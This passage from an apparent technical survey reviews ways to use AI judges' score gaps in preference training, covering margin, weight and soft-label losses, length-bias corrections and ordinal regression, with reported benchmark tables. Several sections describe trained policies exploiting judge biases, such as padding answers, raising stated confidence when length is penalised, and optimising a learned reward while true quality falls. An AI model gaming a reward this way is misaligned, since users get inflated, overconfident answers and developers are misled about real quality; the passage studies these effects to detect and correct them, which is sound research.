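|---|---|---|---|
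| Gemma 2B | GPT-4's scores | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B | GPT-4's scores | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4's scores | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B | Human votes | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B | Human votes | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The larger gains on human votes may come more from handling noise than from measuring preference strength. An answer with 142 votes isn't reliably better than one with 140, but plain DPO treats the difference as certain. It damaged the 7B model enough to push its score below the starting point of 6.84. A soft label close to 0.5 prevents most of that damage, even if large vote gaps contain no useful information about how much better an answer is.

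The gain of 0.13 on GPT-4's scores is small for this test. For each method, Kim and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest MT-Bench score, which makes small differences less trustworthy. When they removed the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs with tied scores and ran plain DPO on the rest, the MT-Bench score dropped from 7.40 to 6.93. The model should learn very little from tied pairs, so a drop more than three times the size of MMPO's gain looks largely like variation between runs.

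A control in the same paper gives every pair the same soft label. Two such runs, with assumed error rates of 10% and 20%, both scored 7.12. If we take the scores at face value, softening the labels doesn't help unless the amount of softening varies with the score gap.

Results on RewardBench, which measures how often a model assigns more reward to the better of two answers across subjects including conversation, safety and reasoning, give somewhat stronger support. For policies trained on GPT-4's scores, MMPO raised accuracy from 59.4% to 62.3% at 2B and from 73.0% to 75.6% at 7B. For separate reward models, it raised accuracy from 63.6% to 65.7% for the smaller model and from 73.3% to 74.6% for the larger one, although the larger one lost 6 points on reasoning.

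Kim and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of n answers. The MT-Bench scores of the MMPO models' picks kept rising as n increased to 256, while those of the ordinary reward models' picks peaked at 64.

### More answers or better information?

Chen and colleagues compared InfoNCA and NCA, which use GPT-4's ratings of all four answers to each prompt, with DPO, which used one pair per prompt. All the models started from the same fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4 and had people compare the InfoNCA and NCA models' answers to MT-Bench prompts with the DPO model's.

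| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.6% | – |
| DPO, best answer against each of the others | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

People preferred both new methods to DPO. But they also liked a version of DPO that pairs the best answer with each of the other three about as much as the new methods, even though it ignores the size of the score gaps. Most of the improvement people noticed could therefore come from using more answers.

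Chen and colleagues also trained a model with InfoNCA on only two answers per prompt, which makes it the same as a soft-label loss. The resulting model scored 7.38 on MT-Bench and 90.7% on AlpacaEval, practically the same as DPO. Training on four answers per prompt produced the figures in the table. So on these benchmarks, using the size of the score gap barely helped when each prompt had only one pair of answers, and the gain appeared only with more answers.

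### Gap matching under ideal conditions

Sun and colleagues designed their experiments so that the score gaps were correct by definition. They chose an NVIDIA reward model as the "ground-truth judge" and used it both to rate answers to 120,000 prompts and to evaluate the trained models. Each pair consisted of the highest-rated answer and another chosen at random. The table shows how often the judge rated a trained model's answer above one from the starting model.

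| Loss | 8B, similar prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval prompts | 70B, similar prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| RPO (coin distance) | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Squared matching | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |

Training models to match the score gaps with the coin distance worked about as well as ignoring the gaps, and using the squared distance worked clearly worse. Using four answers per prompt instead of two made no consistent difference, unlike in Chen and colleagues' tests.

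This is the strongest evidence against a large general benefit. Unlike an AI judge's gaps, these gaps had no noise or bias, and the evaluation scored models on exactly what the gaps measured. However, the evaluation counted only reward, while gap matching aims to balance reward against distance from the reference model, so it could have done better in a comparison at equal distances.

### Human strength labels

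The results of Wang and colleagues seem at first to contradict those of Chittepu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 pairs, using human strength grades from 1 to 3. On RewardBench, the plain loss and the margin loss both reached 91.5%, while the weighted loss reached 92.7%. The weighted loss also scored highest when the reward models started from a network already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, with 93.7%, compared with 93.0% for the margin loss and 92.7% for the plain loss. In UltraRM's comparisons, by contrast, the margin loss did far better than the weighted loss.

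Part of the explanation is that the two experiments measured different abilities. RewardBench tests whether a model can recognise the better answer, while the UltraRM win rate depends on the answers a policy writes. These measures can diverge even within one study. In Chittepu and colleagues' test with 5,000 pairs, the weighted policy had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs, 64.0% against 61.3% for the margin policy, but its answers beat plain DPO's only 50.7% of the time.

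When Wang and colleagues used the same human grades in DPO, the three losses produced policies with nearly identical scores. The length-controlled AlpacaEval scores were 40.4% for plain DPO, 41.1% for the margin and 41.0% for the weight, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, the scores ranged only from 52.6 to 52.9. The weight scored highest on MT-Bench, with 8.74 against 8.66 for plain DPO and 8.58 for the margin.

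The size of the numbers may also matter, because the human grades kept all weights and margins moderate, whereas raw gaps on a ten-point scale can range from 0 to 9. Wang and colleagues also removed pairs on which annotators disagreed too much, and they chose the learning rate separately for each loss. Chittepu and colleagues used one setting for all their DPO runs, which could favour whichever loss it suited best. Nobody has run both losses on both kinds of strength label with the same model, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

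### Large gaps in the data

Developers can also use the gap to select pairs and then train with the plain loss. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for a recent family of Japanese models. The developers had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, rate several answers to each prompt from 1 to 10, then used the highest-rated answer as the chosen one and the lowest-rated as the rejected one. For most of the data, they kept a pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. To limit length bias, they also dropped pairs in which one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.

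Requiring a high top score may help more than requiring a large gap. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately. They rated several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt with a reward model, then used the ratings to control the quality of the chosen and rejected answers in each dataset. Widening the gap by using worse rejected answers, with the chosen answers fixed, raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Using better chosen answers, with the gap roughly constant, raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points. A rule that favours large gaps may therefore work mainly because it tends to select pairs with better chosen answers.

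These experiments used plain DPO, so they don't test a loss that contains the gap. They do suggest a limit on what such a loss can achieve. A pair can have a large gap because its rejected answer is terrible, and a margin or weight based on the gap then emphasises that pair even though its chosen answer may be mediocre.

### When the judge also marks the exam

Most of these improvements were measured with evaluators closely related to the source of the gaps. UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback's scores and gaps, and GPT-4 models judge MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. If GPT-4 overvalues some style, a policy that learns this preference from the gaps will appear to have improved. Plain DPO also learns from GPT-4's labels, so bias in the labels favours both policies being compared. But a policy trained on the gaps may pick up additional bias from their size, which would inflate its apparent advantage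 over plain DPO.

Sun and colleagues' experiments show that a related evaluator can mislead researchers. They trained a new reward model on their preference labels, then trained policies to maximise its reward. The learned reward kept rising while the reward from the ground-truth judge fell, so a researcher relying only on the learned reward would have reported steady progress.

The researchers were aware of the problem. Sun and colleagues deliberately used the same judge for labels and evaluation because they wanted to know which algorithm best optimises a given judge. Chen and colleagues likewise chose benchmarks judged by GPT-4 to match the ratings in their data, but added the human comparison.

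Chittepu and colleagues first checked UltraRM against GPT-4.1-mini, which agreed with it 69% of the time on 512 prompts. They then repeated the comparison on 1,997 prompts with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model from another developer. The gap margin won 62.8% of comparisons with plain DPO, the constant margin 59.4% and the weight 57.6%. PoP with random sampling again did best, at 64.3%. The gap margin's advantage over plain DPO therefore isn't specific to UltraRM. But the constant margin now achieves almost three quarters of that advantage, and each method was trained only once.

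A reward model from another developer can still share GPT-4's preferences. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in an earlier Skywork model when they investigated why it beat theirs on the hardest conversations in RewardBench. The two models scored within 2.2 points of each other where humans had decided which answer was better, but the Skywork model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had decided. The researchers suggest this may be because the Skywork model's training data included comparisons judged by GPT-4. A similar effect could exaggerate the differences between losses, though we don't know whether the newer Skywork model shares GPT-4's preferences.

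Not every result fits the idea that shared bias explains the gains. On MT-Bench, MMPO gained much more when the gaps came from human votes than when both the gaps and the evaluation came from GPT-4. If shared bias explained the gains, the GPT-4 gaps should have produced the larger improvement.

### Length and confidence after training

The effect of the gap on output length varies between experiments. The table gives the mean length of the policies' answers in characters. The strength labels in the last row come from people.

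| Experiment | Plain DPO | Constant margin | Gap as margin | Gap as weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, full UltraFeedback | 1,800 | 1,823 | 1,915 | 1,836 |
| Llama 3B, 5,000 pairs | 1,455 | 1,476 | 1,518 | 1,469 |
| Llama 8B, full UltraFeedback | 1,869 | 1,864 | 1,825 | 1,881 |
| Llama 70B, human grades | 1,502 | – | 1,497 | 1,515 |

For the 3B model on the full dataset, the gap margin made answers 6% longer, too large a difference to put down to chance in six runs. The constant margin added only 1%. For the 8B model, the margin gave the shortest answers of the four. Human grades made almost no difference.

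In the test with 5,000 pairs, length and apparent quality rose together. Plain DPO wrote the shortest answers and PoP the longest, at 1,580 characters, and the three other policies ranked in the same order by length as by win rate under UltraRM. We would see this pattern if UltraRM rewarded length for its own sake, but also if the better policies included more useful content. The pattern did not hold on the full dataset, where PoP with random sampling had the highest win rate but wrote shorter answers than the policy trained with the gap margin.

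The training method can affect answer length far more than the loss does. Wang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with their best reward model, which they had trained with strength weights. Answers grew from 1,729 characters to 2,200, while answers from all three DPO policies were about 1,500 characters long. The length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose to 57.6%, which they take as a sign that the added text was meaningful. However, AlpacaEval's judge was GPT-4-Turbo, and controlling for length doesn't control for confident wording or formatting.

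No published study appears to have isolated the effect of an AI judge's score gaps on length or confident wording while holding the labels fixed. Chittepu and colleagues come closest, because their DPO runs share the same labels and they report answer length. But they had no run with shuffled gaps, which would separate the information in the gaps from their effect on how strongly training pushes the model. Their test with randomly flipped strength labels is nearly the right control for PoP, because it removed the information while keeping the preference labels. They measured accuracy and win rates in that test, but not length.

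Researchers have studied confidence even less, although it would be easy to measure in some answers. In one of Chittepu and colleagues' published examples, the policies had to judge whether a product review was flattering. Five of the six policies, including plain DPO, stated a confidence between 85% and 95%. The PoP policy with random sampling stated none, and UltraRM gave that policy's answer by far the highest reward. One prompt isn't enough to show a tendency, but researchers could collect stated confidences on questions with known answers and compare them with how often each policy is right.

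## Correcting or replacing the score gap

A developer who keeps the score gap can address its ties, noise and biases by changing how the judge produces scores, adjusting the gap before training, or building a correction into the loss. Biases are harder to remove than ties and noise because the developer has to know how much of the gap is bias, and can't work that out from the scores alone.

### Finer scores from the same judge

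A judge that prints an 8 has usually given some probability to 7 and 9 as well. Girrbach and colleagues use these probabilities to compute an expected score,

S = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 10 × p(10),

where p(i) is the judge's probability of printing the rating i. Suppose a judge gives one answer an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4, and gives another an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4. The most likely rating is 8 for both, so the printed scores would tie, but the expected scores are 8.4 and 7.6. The method doesn't sample, so it also gives the same score on every run.

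Girrbach and colleagues also tried asking the judge whether an answer is good and using the probability of "yes" as the score. On tests of which of two answers is better, both this method and expected scores matched or beat ordinary ten-point ratings with ties broken at random, by up to 5 percentage points on average. The probability of "yes" is a poor measure of the size of a gap, because it is mostly close to 0 or 1 and correlated much less well with reference ratings of single answers. With strong judges, expected scores reached a correlation of about 0.6 with those ratings, but ordinary ten-point ratings did nearly as well. There is therefore better evidence that finer scores help identify which answer is preferred than that they help measure how strongly it is preferred.

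A linear model trained on a judge's internal activations can recover a useful score even when the judge's token probabilities are unreliable, as Girrbach and colleagues found for Qwen3 14B. Training the linear model requires access to the judge's activations and a set of labelled answers, and it can learn any bias in those labels.

*What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) replaces the judge's rating with a score calculated from its written critique. The judge describes what an answer lacks, a second model turns the answer and the critique into vectors, and their cosine similarity becomes the score. An answer with nothing missing gets the maximum. Ties fell from 42.78% of pairs to 2.00%, and the average gap rose from 0.93 to 1.40. Random scores would also break ties, so fewer ties alone don't show that the new scores are better. Stranges and Yang did not compare the new scores with human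 judgments, and it isn't obvious that an answer with less missing will be more similar to its critique. The training loss also fell further with the new scores, but this shows only that the labels were easier to fit.

### A direct comparison with a probability

Direct comparison resolved most ties in Landesberg's tests, but it shows only which answer the judge prefers. To get a number, Landesberg asked the judge for the probability that answer A is better than answer B. These stated probabilities had an average error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for confidence read from the judge's token probabilities.

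A probability p stated by the judge can serve directly as a soft label, and log(p/(1 − p)) converts it into a margin or a target for the reward difference. A probability of 0.9 gives 2.2. If the judge is overconfident by 0.12, the correct probability is 0.78, which gives only 1.3, so modest errors in probabilities near 0 or 1 change the result substantially. Asking the judge to compare the two responses in both orders and averaging the probabilities reduces the effect of position.

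Even an accurate probability measures how sure the judge is, not how much better one answer is than the other. The developer can ask about the size of the difference separately, as He and colleagues did, or ask which of two preferences is stronger, as in Chittepu and colleagues' method.

### Several judges and the biases they share

Averaging the score gaps from K judges with independent noise divides the noise variance by K, but the averaged gap keeps the judges' mean bias. For example, if three judges add 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 points per hundred extra words when quality is equal, the averaged gap still favors the longer response by 0.5 points per hundred extra words.

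Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of judges in reinforcement learning in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*. The judges scored a small model's answers against a list of criteria, and these scores served as rewards. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, models trained with a single judge scored between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Training on the plain average of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and DeepSeek-V3.1's scores gave 0.307, lower than training on DeepSeek-V3.1's scores alone.

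Discarding the roughly one in twenty answers on which the two judges differed by more than 30% of the scale raised the result to 0.347. The best version also used expected scores and weighted each judge by 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the judge's probabilities over the possible ratings. It reached 0.364. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the advantage over the best single judge was much smaller (0.412 against 0.406).

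Discarding cases where two judges disagree can't remove an error that both make. The model's answers averaged 1,610 characters before training and between 3,016 and 4,742 after it, depending on which of four judges was used. Some of the added text may have been useful, since medical answers need to be complete. But if these judges all overvalue length, they will agree in favoring a padded answer, and the filter will keep it. Using judges from different companies doesn't guarantee against this, since answers grew longer with all four judges, which came from three companies.

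### Subtracting the part that length predicts

The most direct correction is to fit a line that predicts the gap from the difference in length, then subtract the prediction. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 points per hundred extra words at equal quality, and longer answers in the dataset also tend to be better, by 0.4 points per hundred words. A regression of the gap on the length difference then gives a slope of 0.9, which includes both the bias and the real difference in quality. The table applies this correction to four invented pairs, with length given as the first answer's word count minus the second's.

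| First answer compared with second | Real difference | Length | Judge's gap | Minus 0.9 per 100 words | Minus 0.5 per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller and better | 2.0 | +200 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Padded, equally good | 0.0 | +200 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Same length, better | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Concise and better | 2.0 | −200 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Without a correction, padding produces the same score gap as a real improvement of one point. Subtracting the full slope overcorrects, because it removes 0.4 points of real quality per hundred words along with the bias. The padded answer then scores lower than one that is no better, and the fuller answer's 2-point improvement counts for less than half as much as the concise answer's equal improvement.

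Subtracting 0.5 would give the right values, but the developer can't get this number from ordinary pairs without an independent measure of quality.

It also matters whether the regression includes an intercept. Once the higher-scored answer is labeled as chosen, every gap is positive, and an intercept captures part of the effect of length. In the earlier example with normally distributed differences and a bias of 0.5, the fitted slope is only about 0.2 with an intercept, compared with the correct 0.5 without one.

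A linear correction for length may also fit poorly. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's output from length alone. The reward rose steeply with length among short answers, levelled off among longer ones and sometimes fell slightly among the longest. A linear correction would therefore subtract too much from very long answers. Their method then trains the reward model to produce scores that are uncorrelated with the network's predictions.

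This made the reward model less accurate on test pairs whose chosen answer was longer, more accurate on the others, and slightly less accurate overall. Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss to the model no longer using length as a shortcut. Their test data partly support this, since always picking the longer answer would score 58%. But zero correlation with length is the right target only if longer answers are no better on average, so some of the lost accuracy could have come from real information about quality.

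A correction to the score gap has to fit differences between answers to the same prompt, because the gap is the difference between two such answers' scores. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length over answers to many prompts. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, all four of the strongest reward models ended up with a negative correlation, and for three of them it was stronger than the correlation before the correction. On mathematics problems, the within-prompt correlations were positive after the correction and mostly larger than before. When one of the corrected models picked the best of several solutions, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

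### Shrinking, clipping and dividing the gap

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) measures how far a judge's scores move when only something irrelevant changes, such as formatting. The method then pulls the scores towards a central value and adds random noise, which limits the probability that such a change shifts them by more than a chosen amount. The adjusted scores had a correlation of 61–99% with the original rankings.

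Shrinking scores toward a central value and adding noise may suit a leaderboard, but it does little for a training set. If every score s becomes αs + (1 − α)μ, where μ is the central value, then μ cancels in the subtraction and every gap becomes α times its old size. Halving the gaps halves the parts due to bias and quality alike, so their ratio stays the same. The added noise makes the gaps less reliable, and subtracting one score from another doubles the noise variance.

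Clipping, which replaces any gap above a limit with the limit, does change the balance between length and quality. It helps most when a few pairs with extreme length differences dominate. In the earlier example, where lengths differ by ten units in 1% of pairs, the ratio of length's influence to quality's at the first update was 0.5 with weighting by the gap. Clipping the gaps at 2 points would reduce the ratio to about 0.22, compared with 0.14 for the plain loss. Clipping also limits the effect of recording errors such as UltraFeedback's false tens. The drawback is that a correction of dangerous medical advice, with a gap of 8, counts no more than an improvement of 2 points.

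Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, divide the gap by a measure of how much the two answers differ. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

DCRM = (σ(gap) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1),

where e is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other, and p is the absolute difference between the answers' log probabilities under the reference model. Suppose two pairs both have a gap of 2, so the numerator is 0.38. If e is 100 and p is 20, the DCRM is 0.0031. If e is 500 and p is 150, it is 0.0006. The first pair contains more improvement per change, so a policy trained on it has fewer irrelevant differences to learn.

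Huang and Goyal use DCRM to select pairs for ordinary DPO and compute the gaps with a reward model. Across their training sets, the average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the average gap alone. For a small Llama 3.2 model trained on its own answers, picking the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the largest gap raised the length-controlled score from 22.8% to 24.8%. For a Llama 2 model, it raised the score only from 22.36% to 22.41%. The gap seems to account for most of DCRM's benefit, since removing it from the formula cut the Llama 2 score to 14.8%, while removing the edit distance e raised the score to 24.0%, although two other benchmarks fell slightly.

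Dividing by the distance penalises padding, because 200 extra tokens require at least 200 insertions, but it penalises 200 tokens of useful explanation just as much. It also doesn't protect against confidence bias, since a hedge takes only a few words. If a judge subtracts 0.67 points for a hedge that changes five tokens and moves the log probability by 5, the DCRM is 0.015. For a wrong answer and its correction with a gap of 4, an edit distance of 300 and a log-probability difference of 50, the DCRM is only 0.0014. Two independently written answers will rarely differ by just a hedge, but edited copies might.

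A judge's scores also need rescaling before they go into this formula. The reward model's average gaps were below 0.05, where σ is almost a straight line. On a ten-point scale, gaps can be large enough that σ levels off, so gaps of 4 and 8 give nearly the same numerator (0.48 and 0.50).

### A length penalty is a margin

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the correction into DPO itself. They start from the usual objective and subtract α for every token of the answer, so that the policy maximises

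average (reward − α × length) − β × KL(policy, reference).

Solving for the reward as in ordinary DPO gives the implicit reward plus α × length, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels. With |y| for the number of tokens in an answer, the loss on a pair is

−log σ(z + α(|y_c| − |y_r|)).

This is the margin loss with a margin of α(|y_r| − |y_c|). When the chosen answer is longer, the margin is negative and the pair gets a smaller push; when it is shorter, the reverse holds. With α at 0.01 and a difference of 100 tokens, the first push is 0.27 if the chosen answer is longer and 0.73 if it is shorter.

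For UltraFeedback, Park and colleagues set α to 0.05, which turns those pushes into 0.007 and 0.993. Pairs with a much longer chosen answer therefore hardly count at the start of training. Yet the effect on Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, was small. Its MT-Bench answers became 2.5% shorter on average, with all of the shortening in the second turn, and its score went from 6.48 to 6.50. Results on human preferences were stronger. On a dialogue dataset, policies trained with the penalty won nearly 20% more often than ordinary DPO policies that wrote answers of the same length, although they had also moved further from the reference model.

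The margin can include both a score gap and the length penalty. If the gap contributes s × gap, the total margin is s × gap − α(|y_c| − |y_r|). A developer would get the same margin by first subtracting α/s points from the gap for each token of length difference, |y_c| − |y_r|. The penalty therefore carries the same risk of removing real quality as the correction in the table, and the same uncertainty about how much to subtract.

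Park and colleagues also found that a correction can work on the training data and fail elsewhere. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on the trained policies' own answers, even with the penalty.

### Learning the size of each preference level

With a margin, a weight or a soft label, someone has to decide what number "slightly better" stands for. Afsharrad and colleagues let training decide, using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It places thresholds along the line of possible reward differences, and each grade of preference corresponds to the band between two neighbouring thresholds. The probability of a grade whose band runs from a lower threshold l to an upper threshold u is

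P(grade) = σ(u − z) − σ(l − z),

where z is the first answer's reward minus the second's. The loss is −log P(grade), and training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative thresholds for preferences for the second answer. At z = 2, the first answer is "much better" with probability 0.27, "better" with 0.35 and "slightly better" with 0.20. The remaining 0.18 is the probability of a tie or a preference for the second answer.

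The push on z from this loss is σ(u − z) + σ(l − z) − 1, which is zero at the midpoint of the band. For "better", training therefore pulls z towards 2.25, much as gap matching does. The top grade has no upper threshold, so its push is 1 − σ(z − l), the same as from a margin of l. The method combines two of the earlier losses and learns their constants from the data. It still needs a penalty on large thresholds. Without one, training could keep lowering the loss by scaling up the rewards and thresholds together.

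Afsharrad and colleagues compared it with three losses that use fixed constants. They used HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets in which people graded preferences on a seven-level scale. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, in percent. The last column gives the results for the version with symmetric thresholds.

| Data and model | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
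| HelpSteer2, Llama 8B | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral 7B | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr 7B | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama 8B | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral 7B | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr 7B | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

Ordinal regression has the highest average over the six settings, 78.5%, and the weight is second at 76.8%. But ordinal regression comes first in only three settings, and the differences between models are as large as those between losses. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, ordinal regression predicted the human grade to within one level 72.5% of the time. The other models, with thresholds fitted after training, did so at most 48.7% of the time.

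The method also reduced the average size of the reward difference on wrongly ordered pairs, from 3.83 under the plain loss to 0.50. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the penalty on thresholds also keeps the rewards small.

The result most relevant to AI judges comes from Afsharrad and colleagues, who tested the effect of faulty grades. When they moved labels by one level, RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even with every label moved, compared with 84.3% with clean labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random also did no visible harm.

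Thresholds can absorb a uniform shift in a judge's grades. If a judge describes every preference one grade too strongly, the lower threshold for "better" can drop to where the one for "slightly better" used to be, and the reward differences stay the same. Thresholds can also adjust for a judge that compresses large gaps, provided it compresses them by the same rule on every pair. A developer could therefore sort an AI judge's gaps into four or five grades and let training set the spacing between thresholds, though this experiment used only human grades.

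A single set of thresholds can't correct a bias tied to length. If the judge responds to Δq + bΔφ instead of Δq, each threshold would have to move by bΔφ, which is different for every pair. The reward model can represent this term because the length of each answer can be determined from its input, so the best fit puts bΔφ into the reward, just as gap matching does. Adding a length term to the thresholds wouldn't solve the problem, because the data would fit equally well with the length effect in the reward or in the thresholds.

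### When a bias moves instead of disappearing

Even a correction that removes the right amount of length bias can change other behaviour, as it did in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The reward was the Skywork-Reward-V2 score minus λ for every hundred tokens. They did four training runs at each of three values of λ. The table compares the runs with no penalty and those with the strongest penalty.

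| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Neither accuracy on multiple-choice questions nor sycophancy changed by a statistically significant amount. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes.

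Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that when a policy can no longer gain reward through length, it gains it through something else that the reward model scores highly. Hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to give confident wording higher scores. The experiment shows that the penalty raised confidence and lowered accuracy, but not how much of the loss in accuracy came from overconfidence and how much from saying less.

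A developer who tests only the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers would miss this. A simplified case shows why. Assume that the features of the reference model's answers are normally distributed and the reward is linear in them. Removing a reward of b per unit of length then changes the optimal policy's average for any other feature by

−b × covariance of that feature with length / β,

where the covariance is over the reference model's own answers. Let b and β both be 0.5. If longer answers tend to hedge more, so that confidence has a covariance of −0.4 with length, average confidence rises by 0.4, although the reward for confidence is the same as before. If quality has a covariance of 0.3 with length, average quality falls by 0.3. A reference model whose length is unrelated to both would show neither effect. The test set can't reveal which case applies, because it contains other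 models' answers.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed test set can't always reveal a shift towards another bias. Their proof uses four reference models with the same test set, reward, correction and true measure of quality, so every test-set score is the same in all four cases. After training, the first policy improves with no side effects, the second improves but also shifts towards another bias, the third shifts without improving, and the fourth gets worse without shifting.

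To tell these cases apart, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward in a short run of reinforcement learning, or to pick the best of several answers, and then reporting the change in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. They advise doing this with at least two reference models of different origin. The test covers only the features the researcher chose to measure. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend reporting the overall scale of the reward before and after the correction, since a change of scale acts like a change in β.

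None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with this evidence. Twelve were shown to improve the policy, but without a check for shifts in other features. In the study by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, a length penalty shortened the model's answers from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised its medical score from 0.296 to 0.314. This result is still ambiguous because the test truncated answers at a fixed length, which 43% of the unpenalised model's answers reached, and the reported results don't include the model's confidence.

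### Checks before training on a gap

To find some problems before training, a developer can first compute the share of pairs in which the judge gives both answers the same score. Landesberg recommends reporting this share with the correlation between judge and reference within prompts, and with the share of the possible improvement that the judge's choices achieve. If many pairs tie, the developer can have the judge compare a few hundred of them directly, in both orders. If the verdicts stay the same when the answers are swapped, the judge has real preferences that its scores don't show.

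Next, the developer can regress the score gap on the difference in length between two answers to the same prompt, with no intercept. The slope mixes length bias with real differences in quality, so the developer also needs pairs of answers known to be equally good. To get these, the developer can pad 200 answers without adding content and have the judge score both versions with the actual rating prompt, in separate calls if that is how it scored the dataset. If the differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, their average has a standard error of about 0.07 points. Adding a hedge to each answer instead of padding measures the effect of hedging, but this test should include questions the answering model often gets wrong, where a hedge deserves credit. Either effect should be compared with the typical score gap, because a bias of 0.3 points is minor if the average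 gap is 4 points and serious if the average gap is 0.5.

A second judge from another company can show whether the gap reflects more than one model's biases. The developer should correlate the two judges' gaps rather than their scores, because scores also correlate when both judges rate answers to easy prompts higher. But the gaps can also correlate because the judges share a bias. In the earlier example with a length bias of 0.5, two judges with that bias and independent noise would have gaps that correlate at 0.5 on pairs of equally good answers. Comparing the judges on pairs whose answers have similar lengths removes most of that effect, though a few hundred human ratings of preference strength would be a better check.

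The last check is to train on the same pairs and labels but give every pair the average margin or weight. Comparing a gap-based loss only with the plain loss can be misleading, as Chittepu and colleagues' constant margin showed. Each version needs more than one run, because differences between losses are often no larger than differences between runs of the same loss. The developer should then compare the policies' answers for length, stated confidence and correctness on questions with known answers. If the real gaps lengthen the answers or raise confidence without making more of them correct, the constant margin or weight is the better choice.
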